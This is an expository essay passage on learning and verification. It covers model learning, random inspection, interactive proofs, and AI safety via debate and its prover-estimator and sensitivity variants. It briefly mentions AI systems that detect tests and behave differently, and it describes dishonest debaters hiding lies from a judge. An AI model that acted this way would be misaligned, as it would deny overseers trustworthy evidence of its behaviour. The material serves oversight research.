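The same method would learn the 40-press lock in fewer than 6,000 tries, or under two hours at one per second, because the teacher supplies the code. When the learner first proposes that the lamp is always red, the only counterexample the teacher can give is a series that turns it green. This doesn't contradict Moore's theorem, because the teacher's answers aren't experiments on the machine. When the teacher confirms a model, the learner gets a guarantee about infinitely many series that nobody has pressed.

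Many real machines don't come with a teacher who knows how they work. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples, which suggests that the learner can replace the teacher by pressing random series and checking the results against its model. If 300 in a row agree, the learner has good evidence that its model is wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of such series, because a worse model would pass all 300 checks less than 5 per cent of the time.

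For the lock, though, the model in which the lamp is always red would almost certainly pass this check, because it is wrong about only one in a trillion series of 40 presses. Whether that is close enough depends on whether anyone who knows the code will enter it on purpose.

The learner also needs a way to reset the machine before each query. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later removed this requirement for machines in which every state can be reached from every other. They used sequences of presses that reveal the machine's current state, as one press of the left button does in the four-state machine. The review *Model Learning* reports that the most efficient learning algorithms in use when it was published all followed Angluin's approach, and that security researchers apply such methods to communication protocols.

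### Destructive and dangerous tests

Striking a match shows whether it lights, but also uses it up. Manufacturers deal with this by testing some matches from a batch and selling the rest, much as Moore's experimenter could use two copies of the machine. This works only if the tested matches are like the untested ones. A surgeon deciding whether to remove part of a patient's liver can't try the operation on a copy of the patient first.

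An agent that learns by trial and error faces this problem every time it tries something new. Much of the theory of such agents assumes that they can get from any situation to any other, so they can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents whose choices are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually become as good as the best available from wherever the agent has ended up. Thompson sampling and BayesExp, the exploring agents that avoid AIXI's trap, have a version of this guarantee that holds on average over time.

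To get the guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything. However long it has followed one course of action, there is a possible environment that would have looked the same so far but where another course leads to a much better reward. The agent can't tell whether it is in that environment without trying the other course. But if each attempt carries at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is less than 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

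Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before none of its actions could destroy it. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent from traps, because even the best policy does badly once the agent is in one, so the agent still counts as behaving optimally.

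The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever, since an agent that had found one would have no reason to keep exploring. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent could leave a button alone if it already had good evidence that the button was deadly and didn't insist on a guarantee in worlds where the button was harmless.

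Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor sometimes chooses Mentee's actions, and does so more often when Mentee expects to learn more from exploring. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. In a simple simulation with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and agents that explored everything. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for agents that explore everything, because if the mentor never tries a certain button, Mentee may never learn that the button was worth pressing. The mentor's caution is useful only if it comes from some knowledge of what is dangerous, like the foreman's knowledge of the factory.

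Mooij and colleagues point out that many experiments that would reveal a cause are too expensive, unethical or technically impossible. A test may also fail because its subject detects the test and behaves differently, which is a particular concern with AI systems.

Knowing which test would be decisive doesn't help a reasoner that can't run it. A doctor may know that two diseases cause the same symptoms and test results, and that only examining the brain after death could tell them apart. She would know this whichever disease her patient had, so she can't use it to work out which one the patient has.

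## What does private randomness add?

A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases her patient has could toss a coin, but it would land heads just as often with one disease as with the other. In terms of mutual information, let $\theta$ be the world, $x$ the observations and $c$ the results of coin tosses that have no connection with either. Then

$$I(\theta; x, c) = I(\theta; x),$$

so the coins add no information about the world to what the observations already provide.

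Flipping a coin doesn't raise a reasoner's average score either. If a reasoner chooses between two answers at random, its average score falls between the averages it would get by always giving one answer and by always giving the other.

Even so, coins make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. Some tasks require two identical parties to behave differently, and separate coins can give them different local states. In other tasks, someone could exploit a predictable choice, and a coin can keep the choice secret. For example, if a box-maker knows that a reasoner always says "green" about button 7, he can make that answer wrong every time by supplying box B. A reasoner who tosses a fair coin is guaranteed a half chance of being right, whichever box the box-maker supplies.

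### Choosing a leader

Computer networks often need one computer to coordinate the others. Suppose four processors form a ring, and each can send messages to the next one clockwise. They have no names or serial numbers, they run the same program, and they start in the same state. Exactly one must become the leader, and each must determine whether it is the leader.

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that no deterministic program can do this. If all four processors act at the same moment, they send the same message, so they receive the same message and move to the same new state. The same thing happens in every later round, so if one processor becomes the leader, the other three do too.

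Letting neighbours act at different moments may not help the ring elect a single leader. Blanchard and Guerraoui explain in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* that processors on opposite sides of the ring can stay in identical states if each acts at the same moments as its opposite. Then either the ring gets two leaders or the program never finishes.

Coin tosses break the deadlock because their results are part of a processor's local state. Suppose two processors each toss a fair coin. If one gets heads and the other tails, the one with heads becomes the leader. If the results match, they toss again. The probability of a match is one half in each round, so the probability that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. On average they need two rounds.

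Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, give a method for a ring of any size $n$, as long as the processors know $n$ and share a clock. It works in phases of $n$ steps:

1. All the processors start as contenders. If $a$ contenders remain, each becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$.

2. Each candidate sends a one-bit message, called a pebble, all the way round the ring. Every processor counts the pebbles, so by the end of the phase they all know how many candidates there are.

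3. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain as contenders. If there are none, the same contenders try again.

In a large ring, a phase produces exactly one candidate about 37 per cent of the time. The average number of phases approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows, so a ring of a million processors needs hardly more phases than a ring of ten. The method never chooses two leaders, but it has no guaranteed finishing time. A run could go on for ever, although the probability of this is zero.

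Coin flips work here because it doesn't matter which processor wins. They don't help two copies of a reasoner with boxes A and B, because when the copies give different answers about button 7, both are as likely to be wrong as right.

The processors' coins must also be separate. If both processors use the same pseudorandom generator with the same seed, they get the same results in every round and stay tied for ever. Blanchard and Guerraoui, who allow for partly correlated coins, prove that identical processors can give themselves different names only if any two of them eventually have different histories. A processor's history includes everything that could have affected it. They also give a program that is guaranteed to work whenever the histories differ in this way, provided the processors know how many of them there are. Independent coins make the histories differ with probability 1, but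 an irregular network or uneven timing can be enough without any coins.

### Finding the size of the ring

If the processors don't know the size of their ring, tossing coins can't always make up for it. Suppose a program for counting the processors always gives the right answer in a ring of three, and each processor tosses ten coins before it stops. In a ring of six, each processor gets the same ten results as the one opposite with probability $1/2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. Each processor then receives exactly the messages it would receive in a ring of three, and all six stop with the wrong answer, "three".

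Itai and Rodeh prove in general that if the processors running a program always stop with the right answer in a ring of $N$, they can't always do so in a ring of $2N$.

A program that has a one-in-a-billion chance of error in one ring can be almost certain to fail in a much larger ring. Hirvonen and Suomela (2023) prove in *Distributed Algorithms 2020* that if two processors have matching surroundings out to a distance of $r$ links, they are in the same state for the first $r$ rounds, because nothing further away has had time to affect them. The theorem is about deterministic programs, but it also covers programs that toss coins if each processor's tosses count as part of its input.

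For example, suppose that each processor tosses one coin per round, and that with certain results the processors in a ring of three all stop after four rounds. In a much longer ring, a processor's state after four rounds depends on at most 20 tosses, its own four and four from each of the four processors behind it. If those tosses repeat the pattern from the ring of three, the processor stops with the answer "three". The probability of this is at least $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A ring of 50 million processors contains 10 million separate groups of five, so the chance that no processor makes this mistake is less than one in 10,000.

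Itai and Rodeh use a similar argument for processors without a shared clock. They prove that no program whose processors always stop with an answer can guarantee even a small fixed chance of success in every ring.

The processors can overcome this limit if they know the ring's size to within a factor of two. Suppose they know that the ring has at least 4 and at most 7 members, and that they share a clock. They flip coins to choose candidates, and each candidate sends a bit around the ring. The bit stops after three steps, or sooner if it reaches another candidate. If there is only one candidate, its bit can't get back to it, so it receives nothing. If there are two or more, the gaps between them add up to at most 7, so at least one gap is 3 or less, and the candidate at the end of that gap receives a bit from another.

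Any candidate that receives a bit raises an alarm, which the others pass around the ring. If there is no alarm, every processor can infer that there is a single leader. The leader can send one more bit around the ring and count the steps until it returns. The earlier mistake can't happen because no possible size is twice another.

Without such bounds, Itai and Rodeh give an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. Each processor keeps a guess at the size, starting at 2, and uses random tests to check whether the guess is too low. Eventually all messages stop, and by then the guesses are right with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Someone watching all the links from outside could tell that the messages had stopped for good, but the processors can't, so they never know that they have finished.

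### Inspections that nobody can predict

A buyer wants to check a batch of 10,000 light bulbs of which 5 per cent don't work. She picks bulbs at random and tests them. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of finding a working bulb, so the probability that 59 picks find no bad ones is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485.$$

She therefore finds at least one bad bulb about 95 per cent of the time. (If she never picks the same bulb twice, her chances are slightly better.) The calculation doesn't depend on how cleverly the supplier has arranged the bad bulbs.

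Suppose the supplier finds out in advance which 59 bulbs she will test. He can make sure those 59 work and put the 500 bad bulbs among the others. The number of tests and the proportion of bad bulbs are unchanged, but her chance of finding a bad one falls from 95 per cent to zero.

The coins prevent the supplier from arranging the bulbs around the buyer's choice, but they give her no information about where the bad bulbs are. If the bad bulbs were already scattered at random, she could test the first 59 in the box and do just as well. Random choice also protects her from accidental patterns. If a faulty machine ruins every twentieth bulb and she tests every twentieth bulb, the ones she tests will be either all bad or all good.

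The same reasoning applies to the box-maker who hides a red under the one button of ten that the reasoner won't press. If the reasoner chooses its nine buttons at random after the maker has finished the box, it finds the red 90 per cent of the time, wherever the maker put it.

The buyer's random choice helps only if she keeps it secret until the supplier can no longer swap bulbs. If she announces it earlier, it is no better than a choice he could have predicted.

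Random inspection is much less useful when faults are rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction $f$ of the items, an inspector needs about $3/f$ random picks. If only one bulb in the batch of 10,000 is bad, 59 tests give the buyer about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it, and she would have to test 9,500 different bulbs to reach 95 per cent. Picking bulbs at random also doesn't help her if the test can't reveal the fault, for example if a bad bulb lights up normally and fails a month later.

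### Bell tests

Physicists use unpredictable tests to show that nature doesn't work the way classical physics implies. In 1964 John Bell proved that if distant objects simply carry instructions for how to respond to any measurement, there is a limit on how closely their responses can match. Quantum mechanics predicts that some pairs of particles exceed that limit.

One version of the test is called the CHSH game, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Two devices are far apart. In each round, a referee tosses a fair coin for each device and sends it the result as a 0 or a 1, called its setting. Each device responds with a 0 or a 1. The devices win if their responses match, except when both settings are 1, in which case they win only if their responses differ. They can share any plan in advance, but no signal can pass between them during a round.

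Suppose a plan makes the first device respond with $a_0$ to setting 0 and $a_1$ to setting 1, and the second with $b_0$ and $b_1$. To win every time, the plan would need

$$a_0 = b_0, \quad a_0 = b_1, \quad a_1 = b_0, \quad a_1 \ne b_1.$$

The first three conditions make all four responses equal, which contradicts the last. Every plan therefore loses for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of settings and wins at most 75 per cent of the time. Always responding with 0 reaches that limit.

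This limit also follows from indistinguishability. When the first device gets setting 1, its local state is the same whether the second device's setting is 0 or 1, so its response can't depend on the second setting. A shared list of random numbers doesn't help, because it only selects one of the plans, and none of them does better than 75 per cent.

Devices that share a suitable pair of quantum particles can win with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, about 85 per cent, by measuring their particles in directions that depend on the settings. Boris Tsirelson proved that quantum mechanics allows no higher probability. Over 1,000 rounds, the best classical devices win about 750 and the best quantum devices about 854. The classical count typically varies by only about 14, so the two are easy to tell apart.

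But if classical devices have the settings in advance, they can win every round. The first always responds with 0, and the second responds with 1 only when both settings are 1. They could also be programmed to lose some rounds so that they match the quantum score exactly. To average 85 per cent, they would need the settings in advance in only about 41 per cent of rounds. A record of settings and responses therefore can't show that the devices are quantum without some other reason to think they couldn't predict the settings.

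In 2015 a team in Delft tested two devices 1.3 kilometres apart. Random-number generators chose the settings so late that even light couldn't carry one device's setting to the other before the other responded. The devices won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80 per cent. Classical devices that couldn't predict the settings would do that well at most about 4 per cent of the time. Other experiments have since given much stronger evidence against a classical explanation.

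Distance rules out signals during a round, but some earlier event could have influenced both the settings and the devices. In a 2018 experiment, physicists chose the settings using light from distant quasars, the nearer of which had emitted its light nearly 8 billion years earlier. An event that influenced both the settings and the devices must therefore have happened at least that long ago. No experiment can rule out an even earlier event that determined everything, because it could also have determined whatever the physicists used to choose the settings. Most physicists think this is far-fetched, but their reasons for dismissing it don't come from the test results.

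### A secret number for the generals

Coin flips also help the two generals whose messenger may not get through, but much less than they help two tied processors. In this version of the problem, each general knows whether his own troops are ready, and the two exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, $R$. If either side isn't ready, neither general may attack. If both are ready and every message arrives, both must attack. No deterministic protocol can meet these conditions and also ensure that the generals always agree.

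George Varghese and Nancy Lynch designed a protocol that uses a secret random number. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), by James Aspnes, set it out step by step:

1. General A picks a whole number from 1 to $R$ at random, called the key, and includes it in his messages.

2. In every round, each general sends the other everything he knows. Each also keeps track of his level, which starts at 0. When he hears that the other has reached level $k$, he moves up to level $k + 1$ unless he is already there or higher.

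3. After $R$ rounds, a general attacks if he knows the key, knows that both sides are ready, and has a level at least as high as the key.

Suppose that $R$ is 10 and both sides are ready. The enemy decides which messages to stop.

| What the enemy stops | A's level | B's level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | Both attack |
| All messages from round 7 on | 6 | 6 | Both attack if the key is 6 or less, and otherwise neither does |
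| Messages to A from round 7 on | 6 | 7 | B attacks alone if the key is 7, and otherwise they agree |
| All messages | 0 | 0 | Neither attacks |

The two levels never differ by more than 1, because neither general can move up without hearing from the other. The generals therefore disagree only if the key equals the higher of two unequal levels. Whatever the enemy does, there is at most one such key, so the chance of disagreement is at most $1/R$, which is one in ten here.

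*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) shows that the levels measure how deeply each general's knowledge is nested. A general at level 1 knows that both sides are ready, one at level 2 knows that both generals know this, and so on. The generals would need infinitely many levels to be certain of attacking together. With Varghese and Lynch's protocol, they accept some risk of disagreement and need only as many levels as the key requires.

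The protocol works only if the enemy can't read the key. If he learned that it was 7, he could stop all messages to A from round 7 on, and B would always attack alone. The protocol still works if he sees messengers crossing the valley and chooses which ones to capture, as long as he can't tell what the messages contain.

Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can do much better. To see why, let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance of disagreement that the enemy can cause. In any one run, the two generals' chances of attacking can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because a larger difference would make them disagree with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

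A general at level 0 has heard nothing, so he can't rule out that the other side isn't ready. Since he must never attack in that case, his chance of attacking is 0. A general at level 1 can't rule out that the other is still at level 0 and has a chance of 0, so his own chance is at most $\varepsilon$. A general at level 2 can't rule out that the other is at level 1, so his chance is at most $2\varepsilon$. Continuing in this way, a general at level $R$ attacks with a chance of at most $R\varepsilon$. But if every message arrives, both generals reach level $R$ and must attack for certain, so

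$$R\varepsilon \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{R}.$$

Varghese and Lynch proved a slightly weaker lower bound of $1/(R+1)$. The proof in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* allows a general at level 0 to attack with probability up to $\varepsilon$, although the readiness rule requires this probability to be 0. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum set it to 0 and obtain $1/R$. The protocol achieves this bound, so it can't be improved under these rules.

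In this proof, the chance of attacking must rise from 0 to 1 along a chain of runs, where each run looks the same as the next to one of the generals. Without coins, the chance in each run is either 0 or 1, so the whole rise happens at a single step, and the enemy can choose the run in which the generals are certain to disagree. With coins, the protocol can spread the rise evenly over $R$ steps.

Reducing the chance of disagreement takes more time and makes the generals miss more attacks. They need 1,000 rounds to bring the chance down to one in 1,000. If the enemy then stops all messages from round 7 on, they attack only when the key is 6 or less, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time. With ten rounds, they would have attacked 60 per cent of the time.

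Other random methods improve much faster. After ten rounds of coin tosses, the chance that two processors are still tied is 1 in 1,024. If each of Alice's messages to Bob has a one in ten chance of being lost, the chance that six messages all fail to arrive is one in a million. The tosses and losses are independent from one round to the next, whereas the generals' enemy can study their protocol and then choose which messages to stop.

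Restricting the enemy may help a great deal. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum consider the case where at least one of the two messages in each round must get through. The number of possible runs then triples with every round, and the chain of runs that look alike grows in proportion. The same kind of proof gives a lower bound on the chance of disagreement of only $1/3^R$ after $R$ rounds, up to a constant factor. They don't provide a protocol that reaches this bound, but the bound means the risk might fall as quickly as the chance of a tie between two coins.

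## What can be learned by questioning another party?

The two generals used a secret random number against an enemy who could study their protocol. A weak reasoner can similarly use secret coin flips against a much stronger one that may be lying.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a statement is true. The verifier can toss coins and question the prover before deciding. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, concede that this isn't proof in the strict mathematical sense, because a small chance of error always remains.

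### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but no relabelling turns one into the other.

Anyone can see this with six points. With 100 points there are about $9 \times 10^{157}$ relabellings, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every pair of large graphs. If two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can show it by giving the relabelling. If they aren't, there is no relabelling to show, and nobody has found a short written proof that works for every such pair. Sudan and Sastry (2003), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity*, use this problem to introduce interactive proofs. The protocol has three steps:

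1. The verifier tosses a coin where the prover can't see it, and uses the result to pick one of the two graphs.

2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.

3. The prover has to say which graph the verifier picked.

If the graphs really differ, the prover can always answer correctly, because a shuffled hexagon is still a hexagon. If they are isomorphic, every shuffled graph $H$ is equally likely to come from either one:

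$$P(H \mid \text{first graph}) = P(H \mid \text{second graph}).$$

The Bayes factor is 1, so the prover is right with probability one half, whatever its computing power. Over 20 rounds with fresh coin flips, the chance that it is right every time is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million.

Here the indistinguishability argument binds the stronger party and serves the weaker one, which doesn't even need to know how the prover recognizes graphs.

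A wrong answer is less informative. The graphs may be isomorphic, or the prover may be incompetent or may not want the verifier to learn that the graphs differ.

### When the prover can see the coins

If the prover could see the coin, it would pass every round whether or not the graphs differed. Goldwasser and Sipser nevertheless showed how to change the verifier's questions so that any interactive proof with private coins still works when the prover sees each toss as soon as the verifier makes it.

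For the two six-point graphs, the verifier can ask the prover to show that a certain set is large. The set combines every labelled version of either graph with each relabelling that leaves it unchanged. A hexagon can be labelled in 60 different ways, and 12 relabellings leave each labelled hexagon unchanged, which gives 720 combinations. Two triangles can be labelled in only 10 ways, but 72 relabellings leave each of those unchanged, which also gives 720. The set therefore has 1,440 members if the two graphs differ, but only 720 if they are isomorphic, because both graphs then give the same combinations.

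The verifier now announces a random rule that sorts the combinations into 2,880 slots, and picks one slot at random. The prover must produce a combination in that slot, with a relabelling to show that it comes from one of the two graphs. If the graphs are isomorphic, there are 720 combinations, and the chance that any of them falls into the slot is at most a quarter. If the graphs are not isomorphic, there are 1,440, and the chance is at least three eighths. Over 1,000 rounds, a prover can therefore succeed at most 250 times on average in the first case, while an honest prover will succeed at least 375 times on average in the second.

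The prover gains nothing by seeing the verifier's coin flips, because it can't put a combination into an empty slot. The test only requires that the prover can't predict the flips, just as a light bulb supplier can't know which bulbs a customer will test before the customer has chosen.

The same idea works for other private-coin protocols. The set then consists of the coin results that would lead the verifier to accept, and it is large if the statement is true and small if it is false. *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) presents a version in which the new verifier also never rejects a true statement from an honest prover.

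### What a patient verifier can check

In 1992 Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions with an interactive proof in which the verifier's work grows moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows moderately in the same sense, however long it takes.

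One example is the question of whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 100 moves. With ten choices at each move, there are $10^{100}$ ways to play the game. A computer can search them one at a time using little memory, but it would never finish. Shamir's theorem shows that a prover that somehow knows the answer can convince a verifier that could never do the search itself. It also shows that no such protocol exists for questions outside PSPACE, even for a prover with unlimited computing power.

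The main technique is to turn a claim about a huge number of cases into a claim about one random case. One example has two switches, $x$ and $y$, and the rule "both are on". If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, the rule is the product $xy$, which equals 1 for one of the four settings. A lying prover claims that the rule holds for two. All arithmetic is on remainders after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for a formula that gives the total over both values of $y$ for any $x$. The true formula is $x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 1. The prover needs a line whose values add up to 2, so it sends $2x$.

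2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of $x$. The prover now has to defend a total of 74, although the true total is 37.

3. To do this, it sends a line in $y$ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 74, such as $74y$. The verifier picks another random number, say 5. The prover's line gives 370, which leaves 67. The verifier works out $37 \times 5 = 185$ for itself, which leaves 84, and rejects the claim.

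Two different lines cross at most once, so each random number lets the lie go undetected with a probability of at most 1 in 101. A rule with 100 switches has about $10^{30}$ settings, but the exchange takes only 100 rounds. Using a larger prime than 101 makes the chance of error negligible.

Conversation helps a verifier only because the verifier's questions depend on random coin tosses. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole exchange beforehand, and the verifier could do just as well by reading an ordinary written proof.

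*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes these proofs from "arguments", which need to stop only cheating provers with limited computing power. Like digital signatures, arguments can fail against a prover with enough computing power.

### Programs that check other programs

The prover can also be an ordinary program that may contain mistakes. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the program checker, described in full in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A checker takes one input and the program's answer to it, and runs the program on other inputs to test that answer. It accepts if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly detects a fault if the answer being tested is wrong.

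When a program reports that two graphs aren't isomorphic, a checker can flip a coin to pick one of them, secretly shuffle its vertex labels, and ask the program whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. The checker expects a yes if it picked the first graph and a no if it picked the second. If the program's original report was wrong, the shuffled graph has the same distribution whichever graph was picked, so the program's answer will differ from the expected one about half the time.

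Blum, with Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, also showed how to test a program as a whole. Take a program $P$ that is supposed to read a list of 20 bits and report whether bits 2, 5 and 11 contain an odd number of 1s. With addition in which $1 + 1 = 0$, this function is linear in the sense that Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, defines, because it just adds up selected bits. Every linear function satisfies

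$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).$$

The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random and checks whether the program's three answers fit this equation. If the program differs from every linear function on at least a tenth of the million or so inputs, each trial fails with probability at least a tenth, and 29 trials detect the problem about 95 per cent of the time. A program with one wrong answer in a million will almost always pass, because random checks usually miss a rare fault.

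But the user can correct a rare fault without finding it. Warmbrand (2003) explains how a tester and a corrector work together in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. To find $f(x)$, the corrector picks a random $r$ and computes $P(x + r) + P(r)$. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any list of bits, so if the program is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, both answers are right at least 98 per cent of the time. The corrector repeats this with other values of $r$ and takes the majority result, which gives the right value even at an input where the program is always wrong.

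The method works only if the program behaves like a fixed table, with no memory of earlier questions. A program that remembered $x$ and $y$ could make up its first two answers and add them to get the third. The tester must also know something about the function from another source. A program that always returns 0 passes every trial because $0 + 0 = 0$, so the equation alone can't show that it computes the wrong linear function.

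### Debates between AI systems

Researchers have adapted these ideas to AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two such systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In one of their examples, a debater called Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, so is her figure for at least one half, and her opponent, Bob, chooses that half to dispute. After 30 such steps a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

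In "AI Safety via Debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between two players who both play perfectly. They called such results "analogies only", since they didn't expect real systems to play perfectly.

Shamir's theorem reaches the same class with one prover, but its method needs a rule that the verifier can evaluate at numbers like 37. A person's judgement of whether a passage in a contract is correct can't be evaluated that way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore looks for single-prover methods that work when the computation depends on outside answers, such as human judgements or web pages. It reports a proof by others that no method works for every such computation. If the result depends on all of 1,000 answers, the verifier has to check every one.

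Chen and colleagues give protocols for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. If a verdict on a contract would stay the same despite errors in 5 per cent of the judgements, a false verdict must involve more errors than that, and 59 random checks would probably find one, as with the light bulbs. The prover must also prove that it combined the answers correctly. The researchers prefer this to debate because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

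Bob's task in a debate can be much harder than Alice's. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he doesn't know which range to challenge. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids it by making the debaters write out the full argument, which gives up much of the saving.

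*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that Bob only has to give a probability for each of Alice's claims. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Her reward depends on how far off he was. In the example, Bob can give each range a one in ten chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only 0.1.

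Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using somewhat more computing power than Alice has, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth on average. Here, this computational indistinguishability helps the honest side. An honest Alice can still win if she knows the answers to her own claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that if Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. The proof also requires Alice to estimate probabilities accurately, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists among its open problems.

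The guarantee is also only an average over many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, provide one for each question. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are sound and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them are and do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from her two thirds, and his chance of picking a lie is

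$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If Alice instead names 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could reverse the result. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses even if she is telling the truth.

When each paper's soundness depends on further claims of the same kind, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With three levels, Bob catches a lie in one debate out of 64, so he needs about 190 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If each claim depends on 99 others, checking everything would mean checking about 970,000 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a box that only returns answers.

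All these debate theorems assume that the judge's final answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, whereas human reviewers make mistakes.

### Models that prove their answers

A language model that is right about 90 per cent of algebra questions may still be wrong about the one a student has just asked. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to prove each answer to a verifier. People write the verifier by hand and prove that, for every question and any prover, it almost always rejects a wrong answer. The model's success in proving its right answers holds only on average, over the questions it is likely to get.

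They trained one such model to find greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 1591 and 1073 is 37, a prover can supply the numbers $-2$ and $3$. The verifier confirms that 37 divides both and that

$$-2 \times 1591 + 3 \times 1073 = 37.$$

A model can prove to a verifier that 37 is the greatest common divisor of 1591 and 1073 by supplying the equation 3 × 1073 − 2 × 1591 = 37. Any number that divides both 1591 and 1073 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 37 and can't be larger. The verifier can check the equation, and check that 37 divides both numbers, without trusting the model or understanding how it works. But someone has to define the right answer precisely enough to write the verifier, which is possible for divisors and much harder for a good legal contract.

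### Facts that no answer depends on

Two graphs, a board game or a pair of numbers determine the answer to the question about them. The verifier has the graphs and lacks only the computing power, so by the earlier sorting rule it could in principle have found the answer by thinking.

For button 7, however, no protocol lets the verifier tell a true claim from a false one. Suppose that a prover has pressed button 7, and that a protocol lets an honest prover with box A convince the verifier with probability $c$ that the button gives green. A dishonest prover with box B can send exactly the same messages. The verifier has seen six greens in both cases and its coin tosses have the same distribution, so it also accepts the false claim with probability $c$.

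The same trick fails with graphs because the verifier's input differs between the cases. If the graphs are isomorphic, the verifier shuffles and sends isomorphic graphs, and a prover that copies an honest prover's answers from another case will get the verifier's questions wrong. With the boxes, the verifier's input is the same in both cases, so it has no basis for asking different questions.

A second debater doesn't remove the difficulty. If Alice says "green" and Bob says "red" whichever box it is, and each argues as well as the other could, the judge's chance of being right about one box and chance of being right about the other add up to 1. The debate theorems don't cover this case because they assume the judge can answer the last question correctly.

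The verifier can learn about button 7 if the prover's answers depend on it, as an honest prover's would. The verifier then needs a reason to think the prover is honest or would suffer for lying, and the protocol doesn't provide one. Even an honest prover can't help if neither it nor anyone it has heard from has ever pressed the button.

A prover can also suggest a test for the verifier to carry out, as the teacher did by supplying the code for the 40-press lock. The verifier does not need to trust the prover, because it can enter the code and see the lamp turn green.

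## Can a cleverer reasoner find new kinds of observation?

Pressing the buttons can't reveal the odd part in box C, but a clever reasoner may think of other ways to examine the box. It might invent a screwdriver to open the case, or an X-ray machine if the case is welded shut. Similarly, someone who can inspect the inside of an AI model has evidence that its answers alone don't provide.

Intelligence can suggest that the inside is worth checking, but the reasoner still has to check it.

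### What starlight shows

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* that people would never learn the chemical composition or average temperatures of the stars. Sight is the only sense that reaches them, so he thought astronomers could work out their shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but very little else. He added that a blind species could have no astronomy, however intelligent it was.

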